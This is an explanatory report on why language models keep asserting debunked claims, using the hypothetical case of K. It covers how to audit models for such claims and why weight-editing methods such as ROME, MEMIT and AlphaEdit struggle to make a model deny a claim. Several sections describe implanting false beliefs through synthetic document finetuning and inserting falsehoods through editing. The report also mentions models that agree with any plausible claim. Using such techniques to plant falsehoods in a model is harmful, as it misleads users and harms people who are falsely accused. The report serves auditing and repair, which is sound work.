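The probability a model gives to each of two conflicting claims can depend on more than how often each appears in its training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct ones 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, it gave the correct ones 48.8%, or 49.3% for pairs of equal length, so the correct solutions had no advantage.

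The result depends on the scoring method. Random errors could take about 12 forms per problem in this experiment, and an uncertain model spreads its probability over them. Comparing the correct solution with only the one error that had appeared in training would have put the correct solution's share at 77.6%. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of every error that could have occurred. By this measure, models with 26 million weights or fewer showed no preference for correct solutions, even over random errors.

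An inconsistent error is harder to learn, plausibly because one example gives little help in predicting the next. This explanation is unproven, since two experiments that Krestnikov designed to confirm a version of it failed. In a different set of problems, one false rule was an exception and did worse than the correct solutions, which got 55.6%. Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

If the main result carries over from arithmetic to news, training may weaken careless errors that differ from page to page, but it will not weaken a false claim that is the same on every page. All 400 pages about K. contain the claim that police arrested K. for fraud. Widely reported debunked claims tend to be this consistent because most of the reports come from the same source.

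The calculation also leaves out when each page appears in training. In the training runs studied in *LMEnt*, models learned the largest share of facts in the final 20,000 steps, so a correction near the end of training may have more effect than an early one.

### Whether models favor reliable sources

A few reliable corrections could outweigh many careless reports if models gave more weight to trustworthy sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) provides some evidence that they can learn to do this. In the experiment, each statement linked a made-up name to a famous person, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", and was marked with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while statements with the other always contradicted them.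 The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same strings but no questions to check them against.

The model used the new statements more when they carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. However, on direct questions about who a name referred to, the model did even better with statements that carried a string it had never seen before, and the researchers could not explain why.

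Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested which kinds of text models already favor. They wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with five texts in one style and five in another, and trained Llama 2 on them. The model then gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the social media version in 60.7% of the test statements, and a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9%. Texts with good spelling received a higher probability than texts with poor spelling 59.5% of the time. Newspapers and scientific reports did equally well.

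These preferences would help K. if the false story were a social media rumor and the correction came from a newspaper. But a news site published both, and a well-edited false report has the same marks of quality as its retraction.

Li and colleagues also tested how such preferences arise. They attributed some of the biographies to invented newspapers and varied how often each group of newspapers agreed with the rest of the training text. When one group agreed more often, the model came to favor that group's claims about other people as well. This preference is sensible when most sources are right, but it could work against corrections, because a retraction contradicts most of the existing pages on its subject when it first appears. None of these studies tested whether models learn to discount retractions for this reason.

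In other experiments, a source's reputation had almost no effect on how well a model learned a false claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning to teach false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, typically with 40,000 machine-written documents for each claim. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model learned the claims equally well each time. When they replaced technical language with everyday words, the training had a weaker effect on some tests.

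The results may differ because the experiments set different tasks. Li's team gave the model two accounts in equal numbers, so even a slight preference could determine the result. In the documents that Slocum and colleagues used, every source supported the same false claim. A trusted source may therefore help a model choose between two equally common accounts but not help 40 retractions outweigh 400 reports.

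### Warnings on the false text itself

Publishers can also attach a correction to the original article, for instance as a notice at the top. The warning and the claim then enter the training text together. Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by starting every document with a disclaimer that its contents were false and written to mislead language models. A longer version listed the false details.

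The disclaimers weakened the model's acceptance of claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, such as a false news story that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The report about K. is much more like that story than like a new law of gravity. When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimers, but it did not apply that judgment to what it learned from the documents.

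Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the four larger models in Gracia's side-by-side test, where it chose the corrected wording almost every time once the passages had labels. So a label that works very well when a model reads a document to answer a question may do very little when the same model trains on it.

One form of warning did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which an instruction called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When later asked without that instruction, the model answered correctly. The researchers suggest that it had learned the claim as part of a role rather than as a fact about the world. News articles don't come with such instructions, so the result is more useful to developers preparing training data than to publishers.

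These tests used thousands of documents about a single claim, and none of them explained what had really happened. A real retraction that explains this might work better than a bare disclaimer. Still, the results give little reason to expect that the word "retracted" above an article will stop a model from learning the article's claims.

### False claims that return in new articles

The balance between a claim and its correction can shift again after the retraction, because writers reuse old material. Many of those writers now use language models, and the articles they publish can become input for other models. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) simulated this cycle with four models and 12 factual subjects, each with a true account and a false one. The models' weights stayed fixed, so all changes in their output came from the text in their prompts.

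In each round, two writers running on the same model wrote short articles for a general audience. Their source material always included six items with the false account and two with the true one. After two rounds, Liu split the simulation into two branches. In addition to the source material, writers in one branch received the previous round's articles, and writers in the other received outside material of the same length. Three rounds later, Liu compared 96 articles from each branch.

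Reusing the articles made the complete false claim appear more often, but fewer articles endorsed it. The claim appeared in 92 articles, compared with 85 in the other branch, a rise of 7.29 percentage points. Fourteen articles endorsed it, compared with 22, a fall of 8.33 points. In articles about a NASA briefing, for example, the writers stopped stating outright that the briefing took place in Houston but still reported that other people said so.

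Kimi accounted for six of the seven additional articles, and DeepSeek and GLM showed no change. One AI model judged all the articles. A second model judged them independently and found the same pattern with different numbers. By its count, the complete claim rose from 79 articles to 84, and endorsements fell from 19 to 9. The claim was very common in both branches, which is unsurprising given that false items in the source material outnumbered true ones by three to one.

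Liu also removed only the false detail from the reused articles. Across the 12 subjects, this made almost no difference, since the writers could still find the detail in their other sources. One article about the NASA briefing named Houston again even though the edited text no longer mentioned it.

A developer who later collects the reused articles as training text gets 92 more pages that state the false claim in full, and only 18 of them explicitly reject it. The articles would look like an improvement if they were judged by how many endorse the claim.

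## How can developers find the debunked claims a model still asserts?

Developers usually find debunked claims by auditing the model. They collect debunked claims that the model may still assert and ask it about each one, because the model's weights contain no readable list of claims. The audit produces an assertion rate for the whole collection and a list of the claims that need repair.

### Collecting and dating the claims

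Developers can find most of the claims in databases of retracted papers, the archives of fact-checking organizations such as PolitiFact, and newspaper corrections. All of these contain entries that don't belong in an audit. Journals retract some papers only for duplicate publication, fact-checkers rate some statements half true, and many corrections fix misspelled names. A reviewer should keep an entry only if the retraction, fact-check, or correction shows that the main claim was false, and should write the claim as one plain sentence, such as "Police arrested K. for fraud."

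The list of debunked claims needs regular updating, because courts may convict someone whom a newspaper once cleared. Ordinary test questions also go out of date. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular sets of factual questions and found that a considerable share were outdated, which made the models' scores unreliable.

Each claim also needs the dates of its first report and its correction. Comparing these dates with the model's training cutoff shows why the model asserts the claim. If the first report came after the cutoff, the model can't have learned the claim and is only agreeing with the question. If the cutoff falls between the two dates, as with K.'s model, whose cutoff is day 8, the model learned the report without the correction, and newer training data may help. If both dates fall well before the cutoff, the correction was either missing from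 the training data or too weak to change the answer, and newer data may not help.

### Measuring the cutoff

Developers' published cutoffs are too rough for this comparison. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs by testing what models know about dated news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and picked out 1,713 by hand. The answers had to be unpredictable before the news broke. A typical question is who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel in December 2024.

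Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with two human markers' scores (0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The PELT algorithm then searches for dates at which the average score drops. It splits the timeline wherever separate averages fit the scores much better than a single one. A penalty for each split keeps it from splitting on noise. The team counts refusals separately, because a model may refuse to discuss recent events that were in its training data.

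Measured cutoffs can differ from published ones by many months. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff of its open model GPT OSS 120B, but the model's scores fell in September 2023. When asked directly, the model gave September 2021. The difference affects one of Thelwall's results, because he chose papers retracted at least nine months before any tested model's published cutoff. If the measured date is right, GPT OSS's training data may have included little text about the latest of those retractions.

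Many models have two drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on news from before February 2023, 0.93 on news from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may correspond to different stages of training. But at least 13 of the models they tested, from nine companies, show a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a training stage at once. The questions may get harder at that point, or there may be less of the web text that the companies share.

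Even when a model has a single cutoff, its knowledge can fade over several months. On Pęzik and colleagues' online *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, GPT-5 averaged 1.86 on news from May 2024, 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September and 0.03 for December. OpenAI's published cutoff is the end of September. A correction from August 2024 falls before that date, but GPT-5 answered questions about that month only about half as well as usual. An audit should group corrections from such months separately.

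These measurements are also biased toward widely covered news, since about ten outlets on average had covered each story behind the questions. A retraction that only one newspaper printed may therefore be missing from a model's weights even if the model scores well for that month. The questions stop in October 2025, so they cannot locate the cutoff of a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Asking and scoring

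To test the weights, the developer has to switch web search off. The developer also needs to ask about each claim in several forms, because a model can deny a claim in one form and repeat it in another. For K., these could include a statement to judge ("Police arrested K. for fraud. True or false?"), an open question ("Who is K.?") and a question that takes the claim for granted ("When did police arrest K.?"). Each form needs several attempts, since answers can change, as ChatGPT 4o-mini's did for many retracted findings. The developer should decide in advance how often the model must assert a claim for it to count, for example in at least half of the answers to any one form, since choosing the rule afterwards can produce almost any rate.

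The answers fall into at least four categories.

| Score | Example answer about K. |
|---|---|
| Assertion | "Police arrested K. for fraud." |
| Denial | "No, the report was false and the news site retracted it." |
| Doubt | "Some reports said so, but I can't confirm them." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss accusations against private individuals." |

Combining the last three would hide important differences. A repair that turns every assertion into a refusal reduces the assertion rate to zero, but the model may still rely on the claim when it writes about K. for another purpose.

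Keyword searches are a poor way to score the answers. In their study of the Australian bushfires, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on posts that falsely reported 183 arrests for arson. Of the 15 answers that asserted such arrests, only seven gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for "183" would have missed eight of the 15. The wording of the accusation mattered more than the number. When the training text gave the true figure of 24 but called the cases arrests for arson, 58% of the answers still asserted arrests. When the text correctly described the cases as charges but inflated the number to 183, none of the answers asserted arrests. In K.'s case, a marker should therefore look for any statement that K. committed a crime or was arrested for one, whatever the details.

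Human markers can sort answers reliably if the categories are clear. In a separate part of the study, two people sorted 660 answers about capital cities into six categories, including one for answers that asserted both the true and the false version. Neither knew how each model had been trained, and they agreed on 656 of the answers.

An audit also needs control claims that are true and just as damaging, because a model that denies every accusation would do very well on a list of false ones. "Eric Rudolph planted the Atlanta bomb" is a natural control for the same sentence about Richard Jewell. If the model denies or refuses both, its answer about Jewell doesn't show that it learned he was innocent. K.'s control would be a port official who was convicted of fraud and received about as much press coverage.

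Some models agree with any plausible claim. To measure this tendency, developers can test the model on the debunked claims alongside accusations that nobody made, written in the same style. If a model asserts 8% of the debunked claims and 6% of the made-up ones, most of its assertions of debunked claims may come from this tendency rather than from false reports in its training data.

### People who remember a correction and still rely on the claim

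People can know that a report was false and still reason from it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, a term from a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert that reported five experiments with American students. *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) had already described one version of the experiment, in which 64 students read short messages about a warehouse fire.

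Two groups read that a closet in the warehouse had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One group read a correction saying the closet had been empty immediately after the claim, and the other read it six messages later. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. All the students then answered ten factual questions and ten that required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

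Of the students who read the correction immediately, 91% remembered it, as did all of those who read it later. But the two groups still gave an average of 4.0 and 3.5 answers, respectively, that fit careless storage of the paint and gas, compared with 1.3 in the control group. The pattern held without the few students who had forgotten the correction. If the researchers had only asked directly about the closet, the correction would have seemed to work.

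The size of the effect is less certain. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the 1994 version online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible explanations. Those who had read the false claim gave the explanations based on it an average of 21.7 out of 60 points, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original.

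In an earlier replication that Laurent and colleagues discuss, the control group never read the original claim but did read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read the claim. The correction may have worked, or it may have introduced the idea to people who had never heard the claim, much as a retraction about K. repeats the link between K. and an arrest.

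These experiments provide a good design for testing language models, but they can't show that models behave the same way, because a model doesn't learn by reading and remembering messages as a student does. There is some direct evidence that models need such a test. Ten of the 12 requests in the bushfire study never mentioned arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 false assertions. Requests for a public briefing produced false answers most often, in seven cases out of nine.

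Tian and Rizoiu also compared direct answers with decisions. They trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. They then tested the models in a game of finding a country's capital among eight city cards. The model answered whether the capital was in each of several groups of four cards, and a fixed rule picked a card using only those answers. The rule picked the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time, so a direct question can overstate how much a false claim affects what a model does.

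It can also understate the effect. In a test with fewer false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the false training turned a correct pick into the false capital. Two models trained only on true statements differed in this way in three games on average.

A similar gap between direct comparisons and game results can remain after a repair. When the researchers trained one model on the true capitals again, it preferred them in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of its games, slightly worse than picking cards at random. Models given the same extra training that had never learned the false capitals won 88.4%. Few of the wrong picks were the old false capital, so the repair seems to have damaged the model's answers more generally. The damage was much smaller in a version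 where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to K.'s 400 pages and 40 retractions.

### Indirect questions about K.

The questions about the fire can serve as models for questions about K. None of the questions below mentions an arrest or fraud.

| Question to the students | Matching question about K. | Answer that relies on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| What could have caused the explosions? | Why might the port have tightened its accounting rules that year? | Because of K.'s fraud |
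| For what reason might an insurance claim be refused? | Why might a bank refuse K. a loan? | Because of K.'s criminal record |
| Why do you think the fire was particularly intense? | Why did reporters take such an interest in the port that month? | Because police had arrested an official |

The developer can add ordinary tasks, such as writing a short introduction for K. as a conference speaker or ranking K. and four other candidates for treasurer of a charity. A low ranking for K. would be more serious than a wrong answer to a quiz question, because the user might never learn why K. ranked low.

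Questions like these invite speculation, so they need a comparison. Even the students who had never read about paint or gas gave an average of 1.3 answers that suggested negligence. The developer can ask the same questions about L., another official at the same port whom nobody has accused. If the model's answers suggest fraud equally often for both officials, the questions are prompting those suggestions. If they suggest fraud much more often for K., the false report is probably still affecting the answers, even if the model answers "no" when asked directly whether K. was arrested.

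### What a rate of 8% means

Suppose a developer tests 300 claims and the model asserts 24 of them, an assertion rate of 8%. Another sample of 300 from the same archives would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many developers repeated the audit with new samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate for the archives.

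The Wilson interval is a good choice for small rates. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of claims and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.08 and n = 300, the square root is 0.016. The interval is 0.085 ± 0.031, or about 5.4% to 11.6%. If the archives hold 50,000 debunked claims, the model probably asserts between 2,700 and 5,800 of them, of which the audit has identified 24.

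The developer has to count claims, not answers. If the developer asks about each claim ten times and treats the results as 3,000 separate observations, the interval shrinks to between 7.1% and 9.0%. That interval is too narrow, because ten answers about K. provide almost no information about anyone else.

The uncertainty is much greater for little-known people. Suppose 20 of the 300 claims are about people like K. If the model asserts three of those, the rate is 15%, but the interval runs from 5% to 36%, so the developer can't tell whether the model asserts debunked claims about such people more or less often than average. If the model asserts none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. To show that it is below 1%, the developer would need about 380 such claims, and the model would have to assert none of them. A sample drawn in proportion to the archives will rarely include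 that many, so the developer should collect these claims separately and report their rate on its own.

Intervals calculated from the sample don't account for claims missing from the archives. If a small news site retracts a claim about K., the retraction may never reach a fact-checker or a database, and then the claim cannot be in the sample.

### Reports from users

Users will notice and report some of the missing claims, and people harmed by a false claim may send legal notices. The number of such reports is a poor measure of the assertion rate, because people mostly report errors they recognize, and a user who has never heard of K. has no reason to doubt an answer about the arrest. Developers should therefore keep reported claims in a separate list, which they can use for repairs and for retesting later models.

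A report also doesn't show where the error came from. Tian and Rizoiu write that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers that came from misleading web pages, which changing a model's weights would not have fixed. The developer needs the user's exact question, the model version and any pages the chatbot retrieved. The developer should then repeat the question with web search off. If the claim disappears, the fault is probably in the search results. If it remains, the developer still has to look for a published source, because the model may have invented the claim.

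### Detecting false claims from a model's internal activity

A detector that reads a model's internal activity could in principle flag suspect answers on subjects nobody has thought to test. Elbadry and colleagues built one for outdated facts, using the same 3,511 questions and six open models (2 to 9 billion weights each) as in their comparison of outdated and invented answers.

The detector is a probe, a small formula that turns a model's internal activity into a single score. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number in one layer's list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained a probe for each model on examples in which they knew whether the current office-holder had taken over after the model's cutoff. They applied each probe to the activity at the start of the model's answer and tested it on offices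 left out of its training.

They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen fact that has changed since the cutoff than to a randomly chosen fact that has not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on existing probes for truth and uncertainty, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. These methods failed because a model retrieves a former coach's name in much the same way as a current coach's. It also tends to give the same outdated name each time, so asking repeatedly doesn't help.

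A probe could score well by detecting the year in the question, because questions about later years are more likely to involve a recent change. To rule this out, the researchers restricted the test to years after each model's cutoff, and scores fell by an average of 0.07. The figures of 0.83 to 0.95 are from this stricter test.

It is still unclear how a model's activity could reveal a change that happened after its training data ended, but the data may contain hints. An election may already be scheduled, a coach may be losing matches, or a company may be looking for a buyer. Some positions also change hands more often than others. A probe could use such signs to predict which facts have probably changed, even though the model has no information about whether they did.

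The researchers argue that the probe detects more than this. They gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. In 12 pairs, the older model's probe gave the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time, which shows that the score depends on more than the question. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. The researchers also compared one pair on 985 questions, more than the fifth of the data that the main experiment had set aside for testing. The comparison therefore probably included questions used to train the probes, with opposite labels for the two models.

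Another experiment suggests that the probes may be detecting competition between possible names. When the researchers strengthened a related pattern in the models' activity, the outdated name became less likely relative to the current one, but similar shifts occurred when the original answer was correct or invented. They concluded that the pattern reflects this competition and is not specific to outdated facts. Removing the pattern changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2, so the model apparently makes little use of it when answering.

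This gives some idea of how such a probe might respond to K. If the model's data ended on day 8, the model learned only one account of the arrest, so the probe would have no competing account to detect. If the data included the 40 retractions, the two accounts might compete, and the probe might respond. This is a guess, because Elbadry and colleagues tested only positions that pass clearly from one holder to the next, and they say that contested facts would need new evaluation methods.

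A better approach would be to train a new probe on debunked claims that a model asserts and on true claims of the same kind. The true claims would have to include well-founded accusations, or the probe might learn to recognize accusations instead of debunked claims. The training would also need many examples. For one model, the researchers had only 18 cases in which it named someone who had left the post before the model's cutoff, so the score for telling these cases apart from inventions could have been anywhere from 0.76 to 0.98.

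Even a good probe would produce many false alarms. With an AUROC of about 0.88, a probe might catch 80% of the debunked claims a model asserts while wrongly flagging 20% of its other statements. If 24 of 300 statements were debunked claims, the probe would flag about 19 of them along with about 55 sound statements, and someone would have to check all 74 against published sources.

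## Can editing the weights correct a single claim?

Once an audit has found that a model produces the claim that K. was arrested, the most direct repair is to change only the weights responsible for it. Most knowledge editing methods use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds the part of the model that matters most for recalling a fact and then calculates a small change to it. These methods are good at replacing one answer with another but much worse at making a model deny a claim, which is what K. needs.

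### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward step uses two large tables of weights, or matrices. The first helps turn the token's vector into another vector, the key k. The second, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector.

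Editing methods treat W as a store of facts. At the last token of K.'s name, the key identifies K., and the value holds what the layer has learned about K. This is a simplification, because one value holds many facts and several layers contribute to each fact.

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a test called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer ("Seattle") less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal vector to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring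 a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward steps mattered much more than attention.

### ROME's update

The same researchers used this result to build an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Suppose a model outputs "Paris" as K.'s birthplace and a developer wants it to output "Rome".

ROME first finds the key, k, by running K.'s name through the model after each of 50 short random openings and averaging the keys at the last token of the name.

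It then searches for a value that would produce the new answer, by minimizing

(1/N) Σ −log P_z("Rome" | xⱼ + "K. was born in") + D.

Here z is a trial value that the program substitutes for the layer's output at K.'s name, xⱼ is one of the N random openings, and P_z is the probability the model gives to "Rome" with that substitution. The term containing P_z is the same penalty that training uses. D measures how much the substitution changes the model's predictions after "K. is a", which discourages values that would make the model describe K. as something else. The program takes the best z as the desired value, v, before changing any weights.

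The last step calculates a new matrix, Ŵ, that returns v for K.'s key and disturbs the other stored values as little as possible. If the columns of X₀ and V₀ are the keys and values already in the store, ROME minimizes ‖ŴX₀ − V₀‖² on the condition that Ŵk = v. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The term v − Wk is the gap between the desired value and the current one. C is X₀X₀ᵀ, which describes how keys usually vary, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix's inverse. The added part is one column multiplied by one row, so it is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

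For any other key q, the layer's output changes by the same gap multiplied by

s(q) = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k.

Suppose that keys had only two numbers, that C had no effect, and that K.'s key was (1, 0). The edit would not affect a subject with the key (0, 1), but a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change. The model might therefore also output Rome as the birthplace of a colleague whose key resembles K.'s.

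Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 edits they wrote for the purpose. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that the new answer in CounterFact is always false. A model gives such answers a low probability at first, so they are hard to insert. After ROME's edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer for nearly all the original prompts and 96.4% of the reworded ones. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. CounterFact, the field's best-known test, is therefore a fair test of how well an editor can insert falsehoods, but it doesn't show whether an editor can remove one.

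### Editing many facts

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its creators did not intend it for practical use. Their next method, MEMIT, makes thousands of edits together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the keys of all the edits into the columns of a matrix X and the gaps into the columns of a matrix R. The change to W is then

Δ = RXᵀ(C₀ + XXᵀ)⁻¹,

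where C₀ is a scaled version of C that sets how strongly to protect existing facts. MEMIT doesn't require every edit to succeed exactly. It balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, and it spreads the change over several layers (six in the model GPT-J). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the reworded ones. After the same number of ROME edits, it gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the original questions.

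MEMIT's balance can fail when many batches of edits follow one another, because each batch does a little damage. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by restricting the edits to directions that existing facts do not use. They multiply each change by a projection matrix P, built so that PX₀ = 0 for the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. The edited layer then returns the same values for those keys as before, because (W + ΔP)X₀ = WX₀ + 0. The full update is

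ΔP = RXᵀP(YYᵀP + XXᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Y holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. After 2,000 edits in sequence, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer in 98.9% of CounterFact prompts with AlphaEdit and in 65.7% with MEMIT.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and it is approximate because the method treats directions that keys rarely use as unused. In the same test, the model's score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. That was better than MEMIT's 51.6%, but still a considerable loss for a method designed to preserve other facts.

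### A retraction has no replacement answer

All three editors represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and they swap one object for another. The retraction of the claim that K. was arrested supplies no new object. If the developer edits "K. was arrested for" to end in another crime, the model makes a new false accusation. Ending it in "nothing" suggests that police arrested K. without good reason. The developer could instead edit "K. was" to continue with "never arrested", but this might interfere with every other sentence that starts the same way, including the one about K.'s birthplace.

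Some debunked claims have a correct replacement. For example, an edit could change a model's answer to who the Olympic Park bomber was from Richard Jewell to Eric Rudolph. But ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing how the model completes "The Olympic Park bomber was" may not change how it completes sentences that start with Jewell's name.

Editing in the denial instead, with the prompt "K. was not arrested for" and the answer "fraud", could also strengthen the debunked claim. In ordinary language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, as Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) explain in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. The model's activity at K.'s name therefore contains nothing from the words that follow, and the key is the same in "K. was arrested for" and "K. was not arrested for". An edit at K.'s name makes "fraud" more likely in both sentences,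 unless later layers use the word "not" to tell them apart.

### Testing editors with denials

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether later layers do this. They applied nine editing methods to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. In one example, the model's original answer for the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux is French, and the new answer is English. They edited each model with either "is English" or "is not English", then asked it to complete a sentence ending in "is" or "is not". The table gives the results for AlphaEdit on a version of CounterFact, counting only exact matches with the edited answer.

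| Edit | Sentence to complete | Llama 3: "English" | Qwen2.5: "English" | Is that answer consistent with the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 95.6% | 86.0% | Yes |
| "is English" | "is not" | 73.1% | 63.4% | No |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 96.0% | 93.0% | Yes |
| "is not English" | "is" | 83.0% | 79.6% | No |

The last row is the closest to K.'s case. After edits that denied an answer, Qwen2.5 still gave that answer to the positive question 79.6% of the time. The figure was 97.0% under the measure most editing studies use, which counts a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. Several other editors did slightly better than AlphaEdit on Llama 3, but their exact-match rates still ranged from 75.6% to 86.4%.

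These results lack a baseline from the unedited models. An unedited model might complete "Darrieux's mother language is not" with "English", since that is true, so some of the errors in the second row may not come from editing. The missing baseline matters less for the last row. In Fang's tests on CounterFact, unedited Llama 3 preferred the new answer in only about 8% of cases. After Liu's team had edited it with denials, it did so in 95.4%. The two tests are not identical, but the difference is so large that the denials almost certainly taught the model the answers they denied. The model already outputs the claim that K. was arrested, and editing it with a denial would probably strengthen that claim.

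The failure is less complete than the paper's abstract suggests. On the Wiki-CounterFact dataset, models edited with positive statements repeated the new answer after "is not" less than 15% of the time, whichever editing method the researchers used. Later layers can evidently use "not" in some conditions. Even on this dataset, denials edited in with AlphaEdit led Llama 3 to give the denied answer to positive questions 36.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5 27.6%. The edits were also less successful overall on this dataset.

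Liu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture make a program misidentify what it shows. They think an editing method that searches for the smallest change that produces "English" will tend to link the name directly to the word, regardless of the sentence's meaning. The shared key is a more specific explanation for the same result.

In their other experiment, the researchers turned each edited statement into a true-or-false question. With AlphaEdit on the CounterFact data, Llama 3 completed 95.6% of the sentences with the new answer but answered "true" for only 76.5% of the statements. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers left out statements that a model marked true both before and after the edit but apparently kept those it marked true before and false after. In a clear exception,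 Qwen2.5 edited with a method called EMMET did much better on the true-or-false questions from one dataset than on the completions.

### Answers in the model's own words

Many tests of editing give the model help that no user would provide. In teacher forcing, the program supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer while the model predicts the next one. Some tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they miss any errors the model might make after that point.

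Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) created the QAEdit dataset in *The Mirage of Model Editing* to measure editing under more realistic conditions. They took questions that models had answered wrongly, used editing methods to insert the right answers, and tested the edited models with a standard question-answering program. This is closer to a real repair than CounterFact is, because the edits correct errors.

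Some researchers argue that edits fail in free-form answers because the model has stored the new fact without learning to use it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, add a second stage of training to fix this. In the first stage, the model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the program replaces the final answer with the new one. Training then changes only selected feed-forward layers, and it stops raising a token's probability once that probability has risen by a set factor. In the second stage, the model writes several full answers to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. Answers score higher for a correct conclusion, the right format, no extra text, and reasoning that agrees with the conclusion.

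The researchers made 1,000 edits one after another and had GPT-4.1 judge the free-form answers. These are the shares of edited questions that Llama 3 8B answered with the new fact:

| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 12.7% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 61.0% | 18.2% |
| EtCon | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.7% |

With Qwen2.5, EtCon scored between 59.6% and 75.1%, while AlphaEdit scored 15.9% on ZsRE and zero on the other two datasets. AlphaEdit may have done poorly partly because the edits were made one at a time, whereas its creators made them in batches of 100. EtCon's edits also lowered Llama 3's accuracy on unrelated questions, from 38.6% to 30.2% on ZsRE.

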